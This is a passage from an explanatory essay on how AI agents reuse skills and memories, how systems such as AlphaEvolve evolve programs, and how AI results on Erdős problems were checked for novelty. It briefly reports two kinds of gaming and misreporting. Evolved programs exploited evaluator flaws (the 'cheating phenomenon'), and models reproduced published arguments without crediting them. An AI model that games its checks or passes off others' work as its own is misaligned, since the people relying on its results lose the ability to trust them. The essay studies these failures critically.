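Every new function adds a choice to later searches, just as a macro does. DreamCoder counters this by training a neural network to predict which functions a task needs. When the team removed one part at a time, versions without the network or the growing library generally solved fewer tasks.

Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, used GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft by writing code. When a program worked, Voyager saved it in a library with a short description. For a new task, it retrieved the programs with the most similar descriptions, and its new code could call them. Without the library, Voyager's progress levelled off in the later stages. Other parts of the design also mattered. The number of different items Voyager obtained fell by 93% when it took on tasks in random order, and by 73% when it no longer checked whether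 it had succeeded.

Both sets of results are old, and Voyager's came from only a few runs with a model long out of date. But current agents still use the same basic design.

### What memories and skills add to an agent

ReasoningBank, which researchers at Google and elsewhere introduced in 2025, stores advice instead of code. After each task, a language model judges whether the attempt succeeded and writes a few general lessons, including some from failures. On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, the method raised the success rates of three models by 4.6 to 8.3 percentage points.

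On the shopping tasks, the agent did better when it retrieved one earlier experience than when it retrieved four. Its success rate was 39.0% without memory, 49.7% with one experience and 44.4% with four. Each retrieved entry adds text that may distract an agent of this kind, although it doesn't have to test thousands of rules at each step, as PRODIGY did.

Many agents now use skills, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts or reference files. The agent first sees only each skill's name and description, and opens the rest if it seems useful. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested skills written by people on 87 tasks in areas such as science, finance and software, using 18 combinations of a model and the software that connects it to its tools. With the skills, the average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved.

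The gain was largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and smallest in mathematics and operations research, at 9.7. Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most with procedures that are rare in a model's training data. They rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so the average gain on ordinary work is probably smaller.

A skill is a set of files, so people can easily move it from one model to another. The open-weight model GLM 5.1 solved 58.4% of the tasks with skills, while GPT-5.5 solved 51.5% without them in the same software. A model still has to be good enough to follow the instructions. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the weakest model in the test, gained only 4.1 points.

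### Skills written by models and by people

Li and colleagues also had three agents write their own skills before starting each task. All three scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than they did without skills. In some runs, the agent never opened the skills it had written. In others, it wrote skills instead of working on the task, or the skill was wrong but written with confidence. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports a much smaller average loss of 1.3 points on the same benchmark, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

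This is a hard test for a stored solution because, as *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out, the agent writes the skill after seeing the task and uses it immediately. The agent has no experience of the task to record yet, and no later tasks in which to reuse the skill.

Models do much better when they can test and revise their skills. In *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent tried out a skill, read the records of what went wrong and proposed up to four revised versions, while a separate reviewer rejected changes that had no real effect. The agent's written instructions for this process were themselves a skill, which it had improved in the same way.

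| Skills available to the agent | GPT-5.5, 87 tasks | GPT-6 Luna, 83 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 45.5% |
| Written by the model just before the task | 35.5% | 42.9% |
| Written by people | 66.5% | 56.4% |
| Written by the model, then tested and revised | not tested | 60.7% |

With the original instructions for revising skills, the last figure fell to 55.9%, about level with the skills written by people. The comparison also somewhat favours the model, because Tao and colleagues let it tune its skills on practice material for these tasks, while people wrote theirs independently of the benchmark. The results still suggest that testing a skill matters more than who wrote it.

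### The wrong entry, or the right one badly used

Agents in these tests received skills that suited the task. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) made the test more realistic by adding unsuitable skills, then making agents search a collection of 34,000 skills. Performance dropped at each stage. When the collection no longer contained the skills written for the tasks, agents did little better than they did without any skills, because they struggled to adapt more general ones.

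Better retrieval solves only part of this problem. Luo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Birds with One Stone*, compared several retrieval methods and found that large gains in picking the right skill led to much smaller gains on the tasks. They therefore trained one model both to find skills and to solve the tasks. The model describes the skill it needs, receives the closest match and continues with the task. Training rewards only a correct final answer. Average performance rose by 67% for Qwen3-4B and 35% for Llama 3.1 8B relative to the original models, though some of the gain may come from the extra training rather than the skills.

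In *SkillForge*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained agents by reinforcement learning while a stronger model wrote skills from their attempts. Their tests included ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. An agent based on Qwen2.5-7B solved 77.6% of these tasks after reinforcement learning alone. It solved 89.9% with an earlier system's skill store, which only grew, and 93.6% with SkillForge, which checks and revises its entries. Two general-purpose memory systems lowered the score to 54.7% and 62.5%.

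In an ablation with a smaller model, the full system solved 87.9% of the tasks, and a version without any skills solved 79.3%. A version that had skills but couldn't call them up one at a time solved 77.9%, so the store helped only when the agent could call up individual skills.

### Stale entries and fixation

A stored solution may stop working when a website changes its layout or a company changes its rules. SkillForge looks for such entries by recording what happens each time the agent uses a skill. It ranks them for review by

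(1 − recent success rate) × (1 − 0.5^(n/h))

where n is the number of uses and h is a constant. A skill with a success rate of 30% scores 0.35 after h uses and 0.61 after 3h, because the evidence against it has grown. When Yang and colleagues removed this tracking, the smaller model's score fell from 87.9% to 83.6%. The measure has a weakness, since a good skill for difficult tasks will also have a low success rate. SkillForge therefore doesn't rewrite a high-scoring skill automatically, but has a language model read it first and decide whether it needs changing.

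Starting afresh is sometimes better than reusing an old solution. Chen, Hu and Luo (2026) built MAPLE, an agent that keeps delivery routes, staff rosters and similar plans up to date as requests come in. After each change, a language model assesses whether the earlier candidate plans are still useful. If they are, repaired versions fill at most half of the starting pool for the next search, and new candidates fill the rest. If the model rates the risk of reusing them as high, and a program confirms the changes the model cites, the search starts afresh.

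A record of failure can save work too. In *MemPlan* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026), an agent that fails to find an object in one place records this, and its planner leaves that place out of later plans. Such a record can also become outdated, which happens if somebody later moves the object there.

Even a solution that still works can keep a solver from finding a better one. The psychologist Abraham Luchins showed this in people in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water. After several puzzles that needed the same long method, participants received jars that held 23, 49 and 3 units and had to measure 20. Most used the familiar method, 49 − 23 − 3 − 3, and overlooked 23 − 3.

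In 2025, Zidi Xiong and colleagues found a related tendency in language-model agents. When a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output as well. Mistakes in the store then reappear in new answers, which the agent may also save. MAPLE's rule of filling half the pool with new candidates is one protection against this, since the search always has some starting points that are not based on the old plan.

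### New combinations from old entries

A system can combine the functions in its library into solutions that no single entry contains. If any function can follow any other, 100 functions can form a million chains of three, and the system may never have run most of them. Under the three grades of novelty, a chain it hasn't run before is a new combination of known procedures.

DreamCoder solved hard problems by reusing functions it had learned earlier. It learned to sort a list of numbers by calling a function that finds the nth largest, which in turn called other learned functions. In the language DreamCoder started with, the same program needs 32 function calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimated that a brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years to find it. Starting from general operations on lists, DreamCoder also learned functions for vector arithmetic and used them to express 93%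 of 60 laws and identities from physics formula sheets. People already knew these laws and identities, so they were new only to DreamCoder.

Whether a learned function counts as a new component is less clear. Every DreamCoder function is shorthand for code in the original language, so in principle DreamCoder could have written the same programs without the library. Zito-Wolf makes the same point about PRODIGY, whose rules always follow from information it already had about the problem and its own workings. But the library does change the order in which a search reaches solutions. Programs that use the stored functions become shorter, so the search reaches them earlier, and it reaches other programs later than it would have without the library.

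## How do systems that evolve programs find new algorithms?

DreamCoder saves code that has worked so that it can reuse it on later tasks. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, and its successor AlphaEvolve also store programs, but they devote a whole run to one problem and try to beat the best known solution. A language model rewrites stored programs, an evaluator scores the results, and the good ones go back into the store for further rewriting. Researchers call this process evolution and each rewrite a mutation.

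### The loop, part by part

A user of AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) starts by supplying a description of the problem, a complete program with markers around the parts that may change, and an evaluator, a function that runs a program and returns one or more scores. The starting program can be very poor as long as it runs.

1. Sampling: the system draws a parent program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration.
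2. Prompting: it puts these programs into a prompt with their scores, the problem description and any advice from the user.
3. Proposing: a language model writes a change, usually by quoting the lines to remove and giving the lines that replace them.
4. Evaluating: the system applies the change and runs the evaluator, with cheap tests first so that faulty programs fail early.
5. Storing: the new program enters the database with its scores, and the loop starts again.

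The language model is a policy for editing code, and the evaluator is the verifier. The database supplies earlier programs to reuse. It has to keep varied programs as well as high-scoring ones, because otherwise every prompt would soon contain near-copies of one program. AlphaEvolve therefore borrows from methods that evolve several populations separately and keep the best program of each kind.

Older evolutionary systems changed code using handwritten rules, which were hard to design. A language model is trained on a great deal of code, so its changes are more likely to run and to make sense. Many will still be wrong, but the evaluator rejects those.

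FunSearch evolved a single function of up to about 20 lines. It used small language models and needed millions of samples, so each evaluation had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve uses stronger models and can evolve files of hundreds of lines. It needs only thousands of samples, so each evaluation can take hours.

### Why evolve a program?

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) use a graph problem to explain the choice to search among programs. The task is to connect 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four lines. An ordinary search adds or removes one line at a time and often gets stuck at a mediocre graph. The best graph is highly regular, so a short program can generate it, while many of the mediocre graphs probably have no short program. Searching among programs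 therefore favours regular solutions.

However, a call to a language model takes far more computation than changing one line in a graph. When scoring is quick, a simple search can make up for its lack of direction by trying far more candidates. AlphaEvolve usually avoids this disadvantage by evolving programs that search. Each program receives the best object found so far and a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve it. The program's score is the quality of the best object it finds. One call to the model can therefore lead to millions of quick trials.

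### Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices

A matrix is a grid of numbers. In the school method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, each of the 16 entries in the answer is a sum of four products, which makes 64 multiplications. Additions matter less because the same method can multiply larger matrices by treating each entry as a block of numbers, and multiplying two blocks takes much more work than adding them.

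In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Suppose the first matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second has rows (e, f) and (g, h). The top right entry of the answer is af + bh. Strassen computes it as

a(f − h) + (a + b)h = af − ah + ah + bh

This still takes two multiplications, but each of these products also helps to compute another entry. Over all four entries, seven products are enough.

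A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 grid of 2 × 2 blocks. Strassen's method multiplies two such matrices using seven block products, each of which takes seven multiplications, for a total of 49. Larger matrices can be nested in the same way. A matrix with 1,024 rows has five levels of 4 × 4 blocks, so the school method needs 64⁵ multiplications, or about 1,074 million, and Strassen's needs 49⁵, or about 282 million. A method that used 48 multiplications for the 4 × 4 case, just one fewer than Strassen's, would need about 255 million at this size, a reduction of about 10%.

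A method with 48 multiplications is a list of 48 products. Each one multiplies a weighted sum of the first matrix's 16 entries by a weighted sum of the second's, and 16 more weights determine how much of the result goes into each entry of the answer. Each product therefore has 48 weights, so the full method has 48 × 48 = 2,304 weights to find. A computer can check a method in a fraction of a second by expanding the products and comparing 4,096 coefficients with their correct values, 64 of which are 1 and the rest 0.

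Google DeepMind (2022) introduced AlphaTensor, which treats the task as a game in which each move adds a product to the list. It uses tree search much as AlphaZero does, and it found a method with 47 multiplications for arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0.

AlphaEvolve searched less directly, by evolving a numerical optimiser. It started from a standard one, which begins with random weights and adjusts them to reduce the error. The evaluator ran each evolved optimiser from several random starts and rounded the weights to the nearest whole or half number so that the result would be exact. The score depended on the smallest number of products found and the share of starts that reached it.

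The final optimiser came from 15 mutations. It started from smaller weights, added random noise during the search and penalised weights that were far from a whole or half number. It found a method with 48 multiplications for matrices of complex numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers with a square root of −1. AlphaEvolve also lowered the best known count for 13 other sizes of matrix, but only matched the known 23 multiplications for 3 × 3 matrices.

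Novikov and colleagues describe several of the changes as original. Most of the techniques are familiar in machine learning, though, so the optimiser seems best described as a new combination of known ones. The list of 48 products was previously unknown. The optimiser found it by adjusting numbers, and the language model never wrote it.

### Which multiplications count?

AlphaEvolve's method uses 48 multiplications, more than AlphaTensor's 47 and no fewer than a method from the 1960s. It was still a new result because the three methods work under different rules.

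| Method | Multiplications | Where it works | Works on blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| School method | 64 | Everywhere | Yes |
| Winograd, 1968 | 48 | Only where xy = yx | No |
| Strassen twice, 1969 | 49 | Everywhere | Yes |
| AlphaTensor, 2022 | 47 | Modulo 2 | Yes |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 48 | Complex numbers | Yes |
| Later version of the 48 | 48 | Wherever numbers can be halved | Yes |

Shmuel Winograd's method relies on commutativity, the rule that xy = yx. To compute x₁y₁ + x₂y₂, it expands

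(x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) = x₁x₂ + x₁y₁ + y₂x₂ + y₂y₁

and subtracts x₁x₂ and y₂y₁. These two products depend on only one matrix each, so the method can compute them once and reuse them. A 4 × 4 problem needs 32 products of the first kind and 16 of the second, or 48 in total, and later methods of this type need only 46. But the remaining term is y₂x₂ where the answer requires x₂y₂. The two are equal for numbers and usually different for matrices, so the method fails when the entries are blocks. Novikov and colleagues mention such methods only in a footnote, where they explain that the methods can't be nested.

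Whether a method works also depends on the arithmetic used. An unwanted term that appears twice disappears modulo 2 but leaves an error in ordinary arithmetic, so AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication method gives wrong answers for ordinary numbers. AlphaEvolve's method gives exact answers, but its intermediate steps use complex numbers, and one complex multiplication takes at least three ordinary ones. Google DeepMind (2025) accordingly claimed only to have improved on Strassen "in this setting".

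Mathematicians soon removed the need for complex numbers. A version with 48 multiplications now works wherever 2 has an inverse, which includes fractions but excludes arithmetic modulo 2, where 2 equals 0 (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026, *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*). The first such version needed 315 additions and other simple operations, and Dumas and colleagues reduced this to 204. Judging by only the main terms in the formulas for the number of operations, the best variant with 48 multiplications overtakes the best variant of Strassen's method at about 4,500 rows. Memory use and smaller terms could move that point considerably.

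Nobody has found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 47 multiplications. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists this as an unsolved problem and notes that few people believe 48 is the minimum. One way to look for improvements is to rewrite pairs of products that share a factor. *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition* (2026) proves that infinitely many essentially different methods with 48 multiplications contain no such pair, so this kind of search can't start from them.

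In late 2026, OpenAI's models made progress on a separate question, how the number of operations grows as matrices get ever larger. Applying the 48-multiplication method for 4×4 matrices recursively makes it grow as the number of rows to the power 2.79. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, explains a method from October that lowers the power to 9/4. In November, OpenAI claimed in a preprint that no method can lower it further. According to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, the machine-checked proof released with the preprint is only partial.

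### Sixty-seven problems

Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It matched the best known construction in most cases, improved on it in several and did worse in others. Novikov and colleagues had earlier reported that, on a set of more than 50 problems, it matched the best known construction in 75% of cases and beat it in 20%. Matching a record is less impressive if the answer is in the model's training data, but many of these records probably cannot be improved.

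Some high scores came from flaws in the evaluator. For example, a problem might require a function that is never negative, but the evaluator might check it only at a finite list of points. A program can then score better than any valid solution by producing a function that drops below zero between those points. Georgiev and colleagues call this the "cheating phenomenon". It also occurred when the evaluator relied on a cheap language model whose judgements were unreliable.

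AlphaEvolve normally looks for one object of a given size. In its generalizer mode, it has to write a program that works for every size, and the evaluator averages the program's results over many sizes. The researchers used this mode on the finite Kakeya problem, where the aim is to find the smallest set of points that contains a line in every direction. Each coordinate is a whole number modulo a prime p.

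In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a general construction for every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. Its size is

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

For p = 5, the space has 125 points and 31 directions, and the construction needs only 53 points. The evaluator had tested only some primes, so the formula still needed a proof. Google's reasoning model Deep Think wrote one, and AlphaProof, a system for formal proofs, turned it into a version that the proof checker Lean could verify.

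The new formula improved only slightly on the previous best, which had the same first two terms but left the smaller remaining terms unspecified. In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve's construction matched a published one except in a small part of the space, apart from simple changes of variable. Nobody had given AlphaEvolve that paper, so it may have worked out the construction independently or drawn on the language model's training data.

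For the related Nikodym sets, AlphaEvolve's construction was too complicated for Deep Think to analyse easily. The mathematicians used it as a starting point, simplified it by hand and found a better one.

Advice from people greatly improved AlphaEvolve's results. On one two-dimensional Nikodym problem, its result was far from the best known until the researchers told it what size was possible. It then improved immediately and eventually matched that size. Georgiev and colleagues found that experts in a problem always got much better results than other users.

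Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average, which is quick for research mathematics, but guiding the system to a valid answer can take much longer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering hidden constraints and the scoring rules that worked best.

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding the right combination of standard ideas when people have not had time to look for it. They think the system is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. That puts most of its results in the middle of the three grades.

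### How much does evolution add?

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve without some of its parts on two tasks, matrix multiplication and kissing numbers (the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping). Results on both tasks got worse when the model received the same starting program every time instead of improved ones, and when the prompt contained no background on the problem. Results on matrix multiplication also got worse when AlphaEvolve used only a small model or could change only one function.

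A simpler alternative is to ask a model for many programs and keep the best. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared this with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. They also tried sampling in rounds, where each prompt includes randomly chosen earlier programs that ran successfully, whatever their scores. Every method used Gemini 2.5 models and had a budget of $20 per problem.

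Independent samples matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sampling in rounds did so on six. The table shows results for four of the problems, with AlphaEvolve's results for reference.

| Problem | Better if | Independent samples | Samples in rounds | ShinkaEvolve | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total radius of 26 circles packed in a square | Higher | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63598 | 2.63586 |
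| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1095 | 1.1584 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 438 | 438 | 402 | 593 |

AlphaEvolve's clear lead on the kissing number may not be due to evolution. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice, and either could explain the gap. ShinkaEvolve also uses evolution, and it did worse than plain sampling, though the comparison includes only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and results vary between runs. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its own evolutionary system beat ShinkaEvolve and another open system on six of nine problems at equal budgets, so the design of the evolutionary loop may still make some difference.

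Gideoni and colleagues found that the way people set up the problem mattered more than the search method. All three methods had reached 0.3521 on the uncertainty inequality, slightly improving on the earlier record of 0.3523. After the researchers rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions and be easier to optimise, all three reached 0.3482 for the same $20, an improvement about 20 times as large as the first. Expert advice in the prompt also helped. ShinkaEvolve found the best known circle packing in all three runs with a prompt full of such advice, but in only one of three with a plain prompt.

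The benefit of a stronger model depends on the problem. On an inequality from analysis, Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, but it beat the published record for a few dollars. On Nikodym sets, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Using only expensive models sometimes gave worse results than mixing in a cheap one, possibly because the cheap model's suggestions added variety.

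### Training the model during the search

In AlphaEvolve, the language model's weights stay fixed, so the system can learn from an attempt only by including it in a later prompt. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) introduced TTT-Discover, which also trains the model on its own attempts at the problem. In each of 50 rounds, it makes 512 attempts and then updates the model, for a total of 25,600 attempts. A run with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b costs about $500.

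Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average reward, but a search for a new record needs only one excellent solution. TTT-Discover therefore gives each attempt with reward R an advantage of

e^(βR) / (average of e^(βR) over the group) − 1

where β sets how strongly training favours the best attempts. A further term, left out here, keeps the model close to its original version. Suppose three attempts score 0, 0.5 and 0.6, and β is 50. Their advantages are about −1, −0.98 and +1.98, so training discourages even the second-best attempt. Subtracting the average reward instead would have encouraged both of the better ones.

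TTT-Discover uses a formula much like AlphaGo Zero's to choose which earlier solution to build on. It replaces the average value Q with the best reward reached from that solution, since poor attempts do no harm if one succeeds.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also gave the same model 25,600 independent attempts without training. This control helps separate the effect of the method from that of making many attempts. The table includes a program for graphics processors from a public competition and Erdős's minimum overlap problem, which is to split a list of numbers into two equal halves so that no difference between members of opposite halves occurs too often.

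| Method | Overlap bound (lower is better) | Autocorrelation bound (lower is better) | Running time on an H100 processor, in microseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human result | 0.380927 | 1.50973 | 1,371 |
| AlphaEvolve, best result | 0.380924 | 1.50317 | not tested |
| 25,600 independent attempts | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 5,390 |
| TTT-Discover | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 1,161 |

On the overlap problem, independent attempts were enough to beat AlphaEvolve, although the two used different models. On the processor program, independent attempts produced code that ran almost four times slower than the best human entry, while TTT-Discover's code ran faster than that entry. Training and reusing earlier solutions together made a large difference there, but this control can't separate their effects.

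TTT-Discover fell slightly short of AlphaEvolve on a second autocorrelation problem and did no better than the top human entry in another processor competition. The organisers who reviewed its winning program said its strategy was similar to that of the best human entries, "but executed on better". The program merged more steps, so it moved less data to and from memory.

In *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026), a model did best on a set of programming tasks after one or two training steps, and further training made it worse. The paper's explanation is that partial progress earned frequent rewards on those tasks, so the model had little left to gain from long exploration. That may be part of the reason, but TTT-Discover's problems also reward partial progress. The result may also reflect the experiment's design, which allowed only 320 attempts, one-eightieth as many as TTT-Discover, and lacked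 TTT-Discover's methods for keeping attempts varied.

### Finding a rule for learning

Besides procedures for solving mathematical and engineering problems, a system can look for a better way to learn. Every reinforcement learning algorithm has an update rule, which determines how an agent's network changes after the agent acts and receives rewards. People spent many years designing the rules now in common use. In 2020, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* described a way to learn an entire rule from data, but two years later *Discovered Policy Optimisation* noted that attempts with little built-in structure had still not beaten rules designed by hand.

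*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) succeeded with more computing power and a wider range of environments. Its learning rule is a neural network trained in two nested loops. In the inner loop, many agents play games, and the rule network determines how each one changes its policy and predictions. In the outer loop, the researchers adjust the rule network so that agents trained with it earn more reward.

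The agents' predictions start with no fixed meaning. A human designer normally has an agent predict future reward, but here the outer loop determines what the agents learn to predict. Among other things, they came to predict large rewards and how uncertain their own choices would soon be.

The first version of the rule, Disco57, learned from 57 Atari games. Agents using it scored 13.86 on those games, where 1 is a human reference score, and outscored agents using any earlier rule. The rule also worked on games outside its training, including the dungeon game NetHack, so what it learned was not specific to Atari. Oh and colleagues produced a stronger second version by training on 103 environments.

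This is a previously unknown procedure that produces other procedures. The method gradually adjusts the weights of one rule, whereas AlphaEvolve uses a language model and a pool of competing programs. The result is harder to read than code, so it is difficult to tell which parts are new and which are familiar ideas in another form.

### What the evaluator has to provide

All these systems need an evaluator fast enough to run thousands of times and accurate enough to rank the results. Novikov and colleagues accept that this excludes tasks that require experiments by hand. The score should also reward partial progress. To arrange cylinders so that all of them touch, Georgiev and colleagues scored the distances between the cylinders. This gave better results than they would have expected from counting contacts, because even a small improvement changed the score.

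Mathematical constructions meet these conditions unusually well. Epoch AI's evaluator for the 47-multiplication problem accepts the fraction 1/2 but rejects the decimal 0.5, so rounding can't hide an error. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) presents hard problems for which programs check every candidate without a formal proof.

A noisy evaluator can make a search pick the luckiest candidate instead of the best. Gideoni and colleagues tested this on agent designs that answer competition maths questions through a series of calls to a language model. The search measured each design three times and kept the highest scorer. When the researchers measured the winners ten times, their scores fell. On new questions, all of the winners did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer.

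Simulators can work too if someone checks the results in the real world. Google used AlphaEvolve to improve how its data centres assign jobs to machines. The evolved rule takes c, the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m, the share of its free memory, and sends the job to the machine with the highest

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

A machine scores −3 if the job would use half of its processor capacity and half of its memory, and about −10 if the job would use 90% of the processor capacity and 10% of the memory. The rule therefore avoids machines that would run out of one resource while much of the other sat idle. AlphaEvolve developed the rule on a simulator with past workloads, and Google tested it on recent workloads that the search had not used. After Google introduced it in all its data centres, it recovered a measured average of 0.7% of the company's computing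 capacity.

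## How can one tell that a solution is new?

An evaluator can show that a circle packing beats the best known one, but a person has to supply that record, which may be out of date. A proof has no score to compare. Someone has to rule out every earlier discovery of it, including forgotten ones, before calling it new to the world. Checking whether it is new to the system requires searching the training text, which outsiders usually can't do.

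Since late 2025, mathematicians have worked through this difficulty in public on the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of them before his death in 1996. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, launched a website in 2023 that collects the problems and marks each one as open or solved. A problem marked open may already have been solved. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) explains that "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one.

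### Solutions that turned out to be old

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the claim was soon downgraded because the solutions were already in the literature. The following month, in a chapter on literature search, Bubeck and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, listed ten problems for which GPT-5 had found published solutions. GPT-5 had retrieved these solutions rather than devised them, which was still useful because mathematicians had looked for them and failed.

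A similar mistake happened on Christmas morning. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from a language model. The problem asks whether, for every sparse set of whole numbers, there is a second, very thin set whose pairs add up to all the numbers in the first. Barreto believed this was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself before any human. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, another user pointed out within hours that Erdős himself had resolved it in a 1977 paper. The paper came out before he posed the question, so he had apparently not noticed that he had already answered it.

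Problem 397 was harder to trace. The central binomial coefficient of m is the number of ways to choose m objects from 2m. For m = 3 it is 20. The problem asks whether there are only finitely many cases where two products of different central binomial coefficients are equal. AI systems found a formula that produces infinitely many. In its first example, the coefficients of 3, 4 and 50 have the same product as those of 2, 6 and 49.

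Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia found this formula in December 2025, and GPT-5.2 Pro combined with Aristotle, a proof-writing system from the start-up Harmonic, later found it independently. Somebody then noticed that the problem was essentially Problem 3 from the first day of China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad (Liu, 2026, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*). Two systems reaching the same solution is therefore weak evidence that either worked it out, since both may have trained on the same web page containing it.

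The claim that the solution to Problem 728 is new has held up better. The problem is to determine how large a + b − n can be if a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!. The original wording allowed easy answers that Erdős can't have intended, so the proof adds the condition that a and b stay below a fixed fraction of n. GPT-5.2 Pro showed that a + b − n can be close to any chosen multiple of log n for infinitely many values of n, and Aristotle turned the argument into a machine-checked proof. Forum members searched the literature and found no earlier solution.

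The method is less new than the result. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) compares the model's proof with earlier work by Erdős and by the number theorist Carl Pomerance. Pomerance had shown that for each fixed k, the number n + k divides the central binomial coefficient of n for almost every n. His proof and the model's both rely on the number of carries when adding a number to itself in different bases. The model's proof lets k grow with log n and needs a more complicated divisor. Pomerance then extended his earlier work to get similar results. On the three-grade scale, the proof is a known procedure adapted to a new problem, or at most a new combination.

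### Seven hundred problems, four new answers

These episodes became public one at a time, and people tend to announce successes and not failures. In one week of December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran Aletheia on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open, and they report on the whole batch in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026). Aletheia writes a solution in ordinary mathematical prose and checks it with a verifier that is itself a language model.

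| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's own check | 212 |
| Answers that people could clearly grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct for the question Erdős meant to ask | 13 |
| New, for all or part of the problem | 4 |

Mathematicians, most of whom weren't specialists in the problem's field, first cut the 212 answers to 27, and specialists then examined those. Nobody graded the 488 answers the verifier had rejected, so the study doesn't give a success rate for all 700 problems.

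Fifty of the 63 correct answers solved a question that Erdős did not intend, often a trivial one. Some problems contained copying errors or omissions, but more often a technical term had several meanings and Aletheia picked the wrong one. Of the remaining 13 answers, five amounted to finding a published solution. For four more, Aletheia produced a solution and people later found an independent one in the literature. It fully solved two problems that seemed to have no earlier solution, and answered one part of each of two others.

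The specialists found that checking whether a solution already existed took longer than checking whether it was right. The count of new solutions was once nine. An earlier version of the paper gave five, which *From Solvers to Research* (2026) still repeats, and the latest version gives four. The count fell each time because earlier solutions turned up, not because the mathematics was wrong. Feng and colleagues therefore call their classification an upper bound on novelty.

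The remaining four are modest. Problem 654 is whether, among n points with no four on a circle, some point must have nearly n different distances to the others. Aletheia placed the points on two perpendicular lines, at distances from their intersection that are powers of 3 on one line and powers of 2 on the other. Each point then has fewer than 3n/4 different distances to the others, so the answer is no. Feng and colleagues think the right expert could easily have solved any of the four, except perhaps problem 1051, whose solution they and others later extended into a research paper.

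They also suggest why AI results on these problems so often repeat old ones. A mathematician who found such a simple solution might never have published it, or might have mentioned it only in passing. A remark in a 1981 paper settles Problem 1089, about how many points guarantee a given number of different distances, apparently without knowledge that Erdős had posed the problem.

### Subconscious plagiarism

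Feng and colleagues call it "subconscious plagiarism" when a model reproduces something from its training text without crediting the source. They consider problem 1089 a very likely case. Aletheia's log shows that it never opened the 1981 paper, but contains many references to that paper's sequel.

For problem 659, the team found nearly the same result in a mathematician's 2014 blog post. They searched the log and confirmed that Aletheia had not opened the post while it worked. However, a log can't show what the model learned in training.

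A solution may look new only because it lacks a citation. In its answer to problem 333, Aletheia went through the argument of the 1977 paper and cited the paper only in the last line. Without that line, a reader could have taken the argument for Aletheia's own.

The evidence for unconscious copying is still circumstantial. A model that has read a short proof may also be able to work it out, just as two mathematicians can find the same simple argument separately. One cannot tell from the proof or the log whether the model recalled the argument or worked it out.

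### Why a proof checker can't settle novelty

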